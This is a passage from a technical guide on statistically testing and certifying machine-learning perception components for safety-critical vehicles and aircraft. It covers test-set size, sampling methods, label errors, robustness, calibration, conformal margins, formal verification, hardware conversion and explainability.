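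Even encounters can be too small a unit. A dirty lens on the shuttle all morning affects every encounter on that drive, so the drive is the safer unit. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that testers may count trips, missions or scenarios, provided they can justify the statistical assumptions, such as independence, at that level.

Whether a test set is large enough can depend on whether you count images or flights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Its test set contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. Even if the detector had worked throughout all nine, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 28% per flight. Showing that it meets the requirement of at most 1 failure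 in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found the same problem in two public datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. They tested whether a lidar-based car detector kept its share of wrong detections below a limit. When they counted frames, they had enough data to show that the detector exceeded the limit in some conditions. When they counted recorded sequences, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of the target limits.

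### Testing again after a failure

At 95% confidence, a model that only just misses the requirement still has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers submit ten such models, each tested on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can allow each model only a 0.5% chance of passing, which raises the number of encounters it must complete without a failure from 15,000 to about 26,500.

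Reusing test data can also inflate the measured accuracy, because developers choose models that happen to suit those particular images. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a team compares 50 candidate models on the same 200 test cases. The best model scores 92% on those cases but 86%, which is close to its true accuracy, on a second set of 200 that the team uses only once. The first score is six points higher because chance alone shifts each score by about 2.5 points with 200 cases, and the team picked the highest of 50 scores.

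Once a test result has influenced the model, the team needs new test data or a statistical correction. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), a paper on safe control, recommends either using a new batch of data for each certification attempt or setting aside several separate batches in advance.

The team can use less test data if it limits what the developers learn from each test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which is about AI agents that repeatedly test themselves on one benchmark, describes a method that reports only pass or fail and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of results. For the sign detector, the only sequence that leads to a tenth test is nine fails. The team could therefore use one sealed set of 26,500 encounters for all ten tests, as long as the developers were told only "fail" after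 each failed test.

In practice, developers need to know more than that to fix the model. Durand and colleagues propose a compromise in which a separate certification team keeps part of the data from every collection campaign and runs the tests. Images from the same landing never appear in both the training and the certification set, and a digital fingerprint reveals any later change to the data. After a failure, the certification team may describe the general conditions in which the detector failed but may not share the images.

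This arrangement prevents direct training on the test images, but even a general description of a failure, such as "misses distant runways in haze", carries information from the sealed set into the next model. The set therefore gradually becomes less useful as an independent test. Independent testers also cannot correct faults they share with the developers, such as errors in common labelling instructions or weather conditions missing from both groups' data.

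### Reaching rare failures

Random sampling is inefficient when failures occur mainly in rare conditions. If glare occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, as assumed earlier, 15,000 random encounters include only about 15 with glare. In stratified sampling, the team divides the ODD into conditions, tests each separately, and weights each failure rate by how often the condition occurs. If the component misses no signs in 300 glare encounters, the upper bound on its failure rate in glare is 1%, so glare contributes at most 1 missed sign per 100,000 encounters overall.

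The team still has to show that the component misses no more than about 1.9 signs per 10,000 in all other conditions, which takes about 15,800 encounters without a failure. Stratification ensures that the test covers the rare condition, but it does not reduce the testing needed in the common ones. The team may also have to stage the rare cases. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for planned test-track experiments because rare, high-risk situations are underrepresented in data from a development fleet.

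Importance sampling uses the same idea for continuous conditions such as distance or brightness. The team tests difficult conditions more often than they occur, then weights each failure by the probability of its conditions in operation divided by their probability in the test. Suppose glare affects 0.001 of encounters in operation and half of 1,000 test encounters. Each missed sign in glare has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the component misses 499 of the 500 signs in glare and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 499 × 0.002 / 1,000, or about 10 in 10,000. A single missed sign without glare would have a weight of about 2 and add another 20 in 10,000. The estimate is therefore precise for failures in the conditions the team expected to be difficult, but very unreliable for failures elsewhere. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026)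 proposes an estimator with guaranteed error limits for a finite number of samples.

A redundant design can also reduce the amount of data needed, as *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) explains. If two detectors failed independently and either could trigger the alert, each could miss 1.4% of signs and the pair would still miss only 2 in 10,000. To show this, each detector would need about 210 encounters without a failure. But the team would also need data to show that the two rarely fail together, and two cameras facing the same low sun probably do fail together.

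### Bayesian safety validation

Importance sampling works best if the team knows where the failures are, which it usually doesn't. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method that searches for failures in simulation. They applied it to a runway detector, using the flight simulator X-Plane to generate images from two parameters, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. An operating model gives the probability of each combination in real flights.

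The method tests a few combinations at a time and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untested points from the results at nearby ones, and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round, the algorithm chooses three new points:

1. **Exploration:** a point where the prediction is very uncertain, with a preference for combinations likely in operation.
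2. **Boundary refinement:** a point near the border between predicted success and predicted failure, where the chance of failure is about 50%.
3. **Failure sampling:** a random point from the predicted failure region, with likely combinations drawn more often.

The simulator then generates the three images, the detector processes them, and the algorithm updates its predictions. In the first two steps, the algorithm favors likely combinations less over time, so the search spreads to unusual ones. At the end, the algorithm evaluates the fitted model on a grid of 500 by 500 combinations and adds up the operating probabilities of those where the model predicts failure. This takes little computation because it requires no more simulation.

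Moss and colleagues first tested the method on three mathematical problems with known failure probabilities. After 999 runs, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. Another experiment used 90 runs on a problem with two separate failure regions. Boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because it tends to concentrate on a single region, while using all three steps gave an error of 3.6%.

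For the runway detector, the algorithm found 571 failures in 999 runs. Random sampling from the operating model would have found about 6 in the same number of runs. The algorithm estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Durand and colleagues conclude that the detector does not meet the requirement of 0.0001. They suggest using it only within two nautical miles of the runway, improving it where it fails, and checking selected points in real flights.

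The method is good at finding failures, but the estimate of 0.0058 is weak evidence of the real failure rate. Each run tests one image, whereas the requirement applies to a whole approach, in which the detector sees the runway many times. The search also covered only two parameters and left out weather, time of day and the choice of runway. Unlike the 3/n bound, the estimate does not allow for a small failure region that none of the 999 points hit. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the operating model, which they chose themselves and did not derive from flight records. Durand and colleagues report the same 0.0058 with a different operating model and 33 rounds instead of 333, so the published accounts differ on how the figure was obtained.

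### What simulated images can establish

Simulated images come with exact labels, can show situations too dangerous to stage, and let a tester change one thing at a time. If the shuttle's detector finds a simulated pedestrian at noon and misses the same pedestrian at dusk, the lighting caused the miss. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reviews this use of synthetic images. It also lists reasons the results may not carry over to real images, including differences in object appearance, sensor characteristics and background complexity.

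Performance on synthetic and real images can differ greatly. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) trained a detector of assembly parts only on synthetic images. The detector's recall was 98.5% on synthetic test images but 75.5% on 53,569 real ones, while its precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. The real images had no labelled boxes, so the synthetic and real scores are not strictly comparable, but a 23-point gap in recall would matter far more to a safety requirement than any sampling error discussed so far.

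More realistic rendering may narrow the gap. Some newer simulators use neural networks to reconstruct scenes from photographs, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats it as an open question whether these reconstructions are a sound basis for verification. A failure in simulation is therefore worth investigating, but the failure rate measured there counts as evidence only after a comparison with real images. Moss and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to repeat simulated approaches that are safe to fly, then comparing the detector's outputs.

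### Wrong and missing labels

Real images need human labels, and annotators overlook objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In samples that experts then reviewed, the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure overstates the mistakes, because it includes regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". Many of the other missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which their annotators largely agreed, the missing ones came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

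They then scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. The table shows average precision in percent for three of the six detectors. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Detector | COCO, old → new | Cityscapes, old → new | KITTI, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
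| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, but Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first on KITTI. A likely reason is that the other two had trained on KITTI's own labels and learned not to detect what its annotators ignored. A stable ranking would not be enough anyway, because a readiness check compares a score with a fixed requirement.

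The most dangerous case is a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector overlook, because the test does not count that miss. If the annotators had overlooked 200 pedestrians in addition to the 10,000 they labelled in the shuttle's test data, and the detector had found only 50 of those 200, its recall would be (9,810 + 50) / 10,200, or 96.7%, instead of the measured 98.1%.

Misplaced boxes also affect scores. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimated typical errors from a few recordings and added errors of that size to the labels of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. One leading detector's scores fell by more than the margin that had put it in first place.

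Checking every label by hand is rarely feasible. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, most in the car industry. One described using a trained model to flag suspicious labels, but such a model learned from similar labels and may miss the errors they share. Penquitt and colleagues measured how well such methods work. The best was to review the detector's most confident detections among those counted as false, which found 62% of the label errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes. The shuttle's team should also have people relabel a random sample of test images without seeing the detector's output. If the team reviewed only the apparent failures, it would remove label errors that count against the detector and leave those that favour it.

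### Data that do not represent the site

None of the sample sizes above protects against conditions that are missing from the test data. Suppose 1% of the shuttle's encounters are with wheelchair users and the test data contain none. Even after 15,000 test encounters without a failure, the shuttle could miss every wheelchair user, or 100 pedestrians per 10,000 encounters. Adding more test data without wheelchair users would not reveal the problem.

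A dataset can miss the cases that matter most because of how the data was recorded. A participant in the study by Gopinath and colleagues described a collection of 10,000 crashes that lacked the most severe 10%, because those impacts destroyed the recording equipment. The participant estimated that the missing crashes accounted for 95% of fatal accidents.

A team therefore has to compare its test data with independent records of the site, such as visitor counts, weather data and the times the shuttle runs, and test again when conditions change. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test in that other condition. They also conclude that the test report must give the number of independent recordings and the share of correct detections that the system keeps. The report needs this share because, in their experiments, thresholds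 that still met the target in a new condition did so by rejecting most of the correct detections.

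## Does the model hold up in hard conditions and on the real hardware?

The shuttle's first test showed that good overall recall can hide a failure after dark. The component may have other weaknesses that splitting the results by lighting does not reveal, and it may lose detections when engineers move it to the bus's hardware. The team needs further tests to find these failures before release.

### Testing by slice

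The team takes its first slices from the ODD, because the component has to work in every condition listed there, such as darkness, light rain or encounters with wheelchair users. The team then uses the hazard analysis to add slices for situations where a miss would do the most harm, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked ambulance ten metres ahead.

Checking these conditions one at a time can still hide a failure. The table shows an invented result for 10,000 pedestrians.

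| | Daylight | After dark | All lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 72 of 7,200 missed (recall 99.0%) | 17 of 1,700 missed (99.0%) | 99.0% |
| Children | 5 of 1,000 missed (99.5%) | 15 of 100 missed (85.0%) | 98.2% |
| All ages | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

The component meets the 98% recall requirement for adults, children, daylight and darkness taken separately, but it misses 15 of the 100 children after dark. A component with a true recall of 98% for these children would almost never miss so many by chance.

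A good result on such a small slice proves much less. Even if the component had missed none of the 100 children, the lower 95% confidence bound on its recall would be only 97%. Raising that bound to 98% takes 149 independent encounters without a miss, so the team has to choose the important combinations before it collects the data. It cannot test every combination this thoroughly, because nine yes-or-no properties already give 18 slices defined by one property and 144 defined by two.

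### Searching for failing slices

Software can search the combinations if each object in the test data has labels for properties such as age or clothing colour, but image datasets rarely include them. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generate the labels automatically. Their method cuts each pedestrian out of the image and labels these and other properties using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. A search program then ranks every group defined by one or two properties by its error rate and size.

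CLIP makes mistakes, which usually make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose 70% of the pedestrians it labels "child" are children, and 95% of those it labels "adult" are adults. The detector misses 10% of the people labelled "child" and 3% of those labelled "adult". If x is the true miss rate for children and y the true rate for adults, then

0.70x + 0.30y = 10%

0.05x + 0.95y = 3%

The solution is x = 13.2%, so the measured 10% was too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues apply such a correction after people have checked 60 images for each label. They tested it on portraits of celebrities, for which correct labels exist. The classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women wearing hats. CLIP's labels gave 38%, and the correction raised this to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, however, the correction gave 69% when the true figure was 51%. The correction assumes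 that the classifier fails equally often whether or not CLIP has labelled the picture correctly, but a picture that is hard for one model may well be hard for the other.

The researchers then tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. One slice contained 14% of the pedestrians, and the detector missed an estimated 22% of them, compared with about 6% overall. The worst slices often involved partly hidden people, skin colour or clothing colour. Distance probably doesn't explain the higher miss rates, because the researchers had removed pedestrians who appeared very small.

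This search only covers properties that somebody thought to list. Other methods group images by the internal numbers a network computes for them, which can reveal a weakness nobody has named, but the groups are hard to describe. In the comparison by Gannamaneni and colleagues, the Domino method put 64% of all the missed people into one slice, and its descriptions were often too general for developers to know which images to collect.

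*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the description instead. A language model proposes possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", using general knowledge and captions of the test images. A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the proposal only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. On a benchmark with 21 expert-defined weaknesses, an average of 73% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The benchmark is easier than a real test report because Zhang and colleagues removed all errors outside those weaknesses.

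A slice found this way is a hypothesis that still needs testing. In *VISLIX* (2025), an expert examining a car detector searched for cars in snow and adjusted the selection until it included 5 false detections and 8 misses. Recall on that selection was 0.27, or 3 of 11 cars found. The expert had chosen the images partly for their errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how the detector performs in snow generally. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often do not underperform on the full set of images that match an automatically found slice's description. The shuttle's team should therefore collect new images that match the description and measure recall on those.

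### Fog, rain, noise and sensor faults

Slices only test the component on conditions that appear in the test images. To test harsher conditions, the team can alter existing images with software and keep the same labels. *AegisBench* (2026) traces the standard form of this test to ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial blur, noise, weather and other disturbances at graded strengths. Researchers later extended the idea to driving. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), one set of tests for 3D object detectors applies 27 types of disturbance to three driving datasets.

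Realistic fog requires the distance to each point in the image. A common model calculates the brightness of a pixel as

new brightness = t × original brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, with t = e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of the original contrast and one 40 metres away keeps 30%. A program that simply made the whole image greyer would treat the two alike, and would give the wrong impression of the distance at which detection fails. The formula also assumes even fog in daylight. Glare depends heavily on the lens and sensor, so the team would do better to film it with the shuttle's own camera at sunrise.

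*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four current detectors on images with mixed disturbances, and the average precision of all four fell steadily as the disturbances grew stronger. The team can therefore look for the disturbance strength at which recall drops below the requirement. It also has to justify how strong a disturbance the component must withstand, using weather records for the site or the limits of human vision.

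Sensor faults need separate tests. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applied 16 kinds of fault and disturbance to six detectors that combine several sensors. Losing a camera or some of its frames had little effect on its own, but simultaneous failures in several sensors, or misaligned sensors, caused large drops in performance. Performance on undisturbed data also predicted robustness poorly. A shuttle that detects pedestrians with a camera alone has no second sensor to compensate, so even a single camera fault is serious.

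### Five detectors in real bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. All five did worst at night, with mean average precision 50% to 63% lower than on clear days. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of YOLO11m, the detector that performed best in clear weather.

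| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 | 2,000 |
| Pedestrians | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 | 829 |
| Buses | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 | 57 |
| Trucks | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 | 22 |
| Mean | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | |

The mean gives 22 trucks as much weight as 2,000 cars, which exaggerates the overall decline. For cars and pedestrians alone, average precision falls by 27% at night instead of 54%. The results for buses are also uncertain, because the fog images contain only 23 of them. Some of the differences may come from the cameras and streets, which changed between datasets along with the weather.

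The pedestrian figures rest on more data and are worrying for a safety function. At night, YOLO11m's recall for pedestrians fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its detections were about as reliable, but it missed many more people, and the misses could not be seen in its output. The experiment does not show how a detector trained on night images would perform.

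Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep in bad weather. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. But YOLO11m still scores higher in bad weather, averaging 51% against Faster R-CNN's 45%. A readiness check should use the bad-weather score itself.

Railway developers have had fewer public tests of this kind. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark suite for railway perception, including tests for detecting objects and tracks.

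### Do the confidence scores mean anything?

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the boxes with a score around 0.9, about 90% should match a real object. To measure this, testers group the boxes by score and find the gap between the average score in each group and the share of boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group. If 100 boxes have an average score of 0.9 and 72 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.18.

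The shuttle's planning software might brake gently at a score of 0.5 and hard at 0.9, so badly calibrated scores could make it react wrongly. But a well-calibrated detector can still miss objects. In the weather experiment, YOLO11m's calibration error was 0.021 on clear days and only 0.014 at night, when it missed nearly two-thirds of the pedestrians. A missed pedestrian has no box, and so no score to include in the calibration error. A detector can also reach a very low calibration error by outputting thousands of boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong. The team should calculate the error only for boxes above the minimum score that the component will use.

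Developers can improve the scores by fitting a correction on labelled images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an earlier study in which such a correction reduced a detector's calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. The correction changes only the scores, so the fog still made the detector's boxes less accurate.

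### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to set a safety margin for its future outputs. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a landing system that detects the runway, crops the image to the detected box and locates the runway's corners. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the system may miss a corner and misjudge the aircraft's position.

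To calculate the margin, the team runs the finished detector on labelled calibration images not used in training. For each side of the box, it records how many pixels that side would have had to move outwards to include the whole runway. Suppose there are 999 calibration images and the enlarged box may cut off part of the runway in at most 10% of cases. Each of the four sides gets a quarter of this allowance, or 2.5%. The team sorts the 999 values for the right side from smallest to largest and takes the 975th (0.975 × 1,000). If that value is 9 pixels, the system moves the right side of every future box outwards by 9 pixels. The team calculates the margins for the other three sides in the same way.

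The method then guarantees

P(the enlarged box contains the whole object) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted failure rate, here 0.1. The guarantee holds for any detector, however poor, although a poor one will need large margins. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new image and the calibration images could be shuffled without changing their statistical properties. If the calibration images come from clear days and the aircraft lands in fog, the guarantee no longer applies. It is also an average over all images, so the failures may all occur at the same airport.

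Zouzou and colleagues tested two YOLO detectors on real and simulated landing images. Both had an average precision above 96% at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, average precision fell to about 1%. They then enlarged the boxes, aiming for 70% to contain the whole runway, and between 74% and 77% did. The average margin added was 7 to 12 pixels per side, which made the boxes 11% to 16% larger in each direction.

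The experiment shows that the usual score suited this task poorly, but a system that cuts off the runway in a quarter of the images is far from ready for use. A stricter target would need wider margins and much more data. If the permitted failure rate were 1 in 10,000, each side would be allowed a rate of 1 in 40,000, and calculating any finite margin would require at least 39,999 calibration images.

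A margin cannot help if the detector misses the object. The railway study *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) enlarged boxes around signals in 3,414 images taken from a train driver's viewpoint. Taylor and colleagues report that two of its three detectors could not meet the target with any margin, because they found nothing in some images. The third detector's boxes had to grow by a factor of 1.56 in each direction to cover most of each signal's area on average, which left about 9% of the area uncovered. A stricter method, which aimed to contain whole signals, needed boxes almost ten times as large in each direction.

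To include missed objects in the guarantee, Taylor and colleagues calibrate the minimum confidence score instead of the box. They choose the highest minimum score that satisfies

(n × average share of objects missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images. With α set at 20%, a single minimum score for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. A minimum score calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate scores for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but at night the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. The guarantee is correct, but a shuttle that braked for those boxes would never move.

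### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibrating the component separately for each condition works only if it can identify the condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image, but their estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. The same difficulty affects any runtime monitor that has to recognise an out-of-distribution input.

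Testers usually measure such a monitor by the share of unusual images it rejects and the share of normal images it rejects by mistake. Neither figure shows whether the monitor rejects images when the detector starts to fail, which the team can check by running the monitor and detector on the same fog test. In this invented example, the last column assumes that the monitor is equally likely to reject an image whether or not the detector has missed someone in it.

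| Visibility | Pedestrians missed by the detector | Images rejected by the monitor | Pedestrians missed without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 m | 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 m | 3% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 100 m | 10% | 40% | 6.0% |
| 50 m | 40% | 98% | 0.8% |

The risk is greatest in moderate fog, when the detector already misses many people but the monitor does not yet flag the images as abnormal. A test that used only clear images and very thick fog would give excellent results without revealing this problem. The team should repeat the measurement with unfamiliar objects, such as a person in a carnival costume, because a monitor that recognises fog may not recognise those.

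A monitor can also check the model's output instead of the image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The model locates several points on the runway, which must all be consistent with a single aircraft position. If one point is strongly inconsistent with the others, the system can reject the result. This works well for a runway with a known shape, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable geometry to check against.

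### What formal verification can prove

All these tests use a limited number of images, whereas formal verification covers infinitely many variations of one image. The user sets a limit on how far each pixel may change, and a program tries to prove that no permitted change makes the network fail to detect the object.

One technique, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for every value the network computes. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b and replaces negative results with zero. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the output is 0.3. If both inputs may rise or fall by up to 0.1, the result of 2a − 3b lies between 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the output lies between 0 and 0.8. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation through to the final scores. If the lowest possible pedestrian score is above the minimum for detection, the network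 cannot miss that pedestrian under any permitted change.

The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the result is often inconclusive. When the ranges don't settle whether a unit outputs zero, more exact tools check both cases. With 30 such units there can be a billion combinations, which is why network size is the main obstacle.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that tested their tools on 25 benchmarks. One benchmark was a much reduced YOLO detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, which each contain about 8,000 colour values, compared with 6.2 million in an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 competition still compared tools on scale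 and speed.

*LipSSD* (2026) describes a runway detector that researchers trained and verified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. It concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models. It also describes median smoothing, a statistical alternative that runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median result. This can limit how far a small change to the image moves the predicted box, but the repeated runs make it slow.

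The other limitation would remain even with larger networks. Durand and colleagues point out that most verification methods deal with noise in individual pixels, not with changes in brightness or scale. A raincoat or a patch of fog changes an image far more than the noise these methods allow for. For the shuttle, a proof could show that sensor noise will not make the detector miss a particular pedestrian in a particular image, but not that the detector finds pedestrians in general.

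### From the training computer to the shuttle

A model's outputs can change when engineers convert it for its target computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics developer Daedalean, explains why this happens.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, often by replacing 32-bit decimals with 8-bit whole numbers. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if they cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart, and the converter rounds every number to the nearest one. For the intermediate results inside the network, engineers commonly choose the range by running the model on sample images. If those images include no low sun, glare may later produce a value of 1.5, which the converted model cuts to 1. A range from −10 to 10 would avoid this but make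 the gaps between values ten times larger. The sample images therefore have to cover the ODD, just as the test images do. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it.

Pruning removes connections that contribute little. In an example from Cima and colleagues, researchers removed about 30% of the calculations from an image classifier, and its error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. That average, measured on small pictures of single objects, is reassuring, but it does not show which decisions changed.

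A conversion can change the result even when the model stays mathematically the same. To save time, the software may merge several layers into one step or add numbers in a different order, which affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can move a score across the minimum.

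The software around the model can also introduce errors. When Taylor and colleagues reproduced a published conformal method with its official code, the boxes came out smaller than the paper reported. They thought the most likely cause was how the detector's software rescaled boxes when it processed several images together. A box margin calculated with one version of that software could be too small for another.

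### Comparing the two versions

Cima and colleagues describe several degrees of agreement between the original and the converted model. The strictest requires identical outputs for every input. A weaker one allows outputs to differ slightly, but the limit on the difference must hold for every input. The weakest requires agreement only on average or for nearly all inputs. Proving the stricter forms is often impossible, because pruning and quantisation change the model and because manufacturers of graphics processors do not disclose how their hardware and drivers work. The report's solution is to measure performance directly on the converted model running on the target computer. Comparing it with the original then mainly helps to trace where any loss of performance arose.

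That comparison should match individual detections, because totals can hide changes. Suppose the original model finds 9,810 of the shuttle's 10,000 test pedestrians and the converted model finds 9,805. Recall has fallen by only 0.05 percentage points, but the converted model might have missed 60 pedestrians that the original found and found 55 that the original missed. If 40 of those 60 were after dark and all 55 were in daylight, recall for the 1,000 pedestrians after dark would have dropped by four percentage points. The team should list every lost detection, check whether they are concentrated in particular slices, and work out how hard the shuttle would have had to brake in each case.

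### Measuring the slowest response

Cima and colleagues also list execution time and memory use among the properties to verify on the target computer. The shuttle's component must produce its output within 100 milliseconds of camera exposure. Engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take, because an average of 60 milliseconds would not show that it always meets this limit.

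For simple processors, developers can use the program and a detailed model of the hardware to calculate an upper limit on running time. This is rarely possible for graphics processors, because manufacturers keep the necessary details secret. Cima and colleagues note that custom chips give developers more control, but developers then have to design and verify the chip's logic themselves.

The usual alternative is to measure the time on the target computer under the worst conditions the team can create, with all the shuttle's other programs running and the computer as hot as it could get in summer. The test images should show a crowd, such as one at the hospital entrance. The network performs roughly the same calculations for every image, but the program that removes duplicate boxes takes longer when many people are in view, so times measured on an empty road would understate the worst case.

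The team then takes the longest measured time and adds a margin, or fits a statistical distribution to the longest times and estimates how often the component would exceed the limit. Both approaches depend on testing the slowest situations. If none of 100,000 measured images took longer than 100 milliseconds, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 could still take longer. At ten images per second, the shuttle processes 288,000 images in an eight-hour day, so up to about nine could be late.

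One late image does little harm if the next arrives on time, but an overheated computer may slow down for minutes and delay many images in a row. The test therefore has to record the longest run of late images, and the shuttle needs a separate timer that reports "not available" when an output does not arrive.

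## What can an explainability analysis reveal that a test score cannot?

A test score measures how often the component was right, but it may have been right for a reason that will not hold in service. Suppose the people who collected images for the hospital shuttle mostly parked beside zebra crossings, so that 9,500 of the 10,000 test pedestrians are on a crossing. The detector has learned to detect upright shapes above white stripes. It finds 99% of the pedestrians on crossings but only 80% of those who step into the road elsewhere. Its overall recall is still 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%, so it passes.

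If a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of a crossing, testing it on pedestrians away from crossings would reveal this, but only if someone thought of that test and had enough images for it. An explainability analysis can draw attention to the stripes before the team has any images of pedestrians without them.

### A horse classifier that relied on a tag

The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some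 images, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

When the researchers then cut the tag out of the images, the older classifier's horse score fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's label changed from car to horse. Test accuracy had not revealed this reliance on the tag, because the tag also appeared with horses in the test set. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues.

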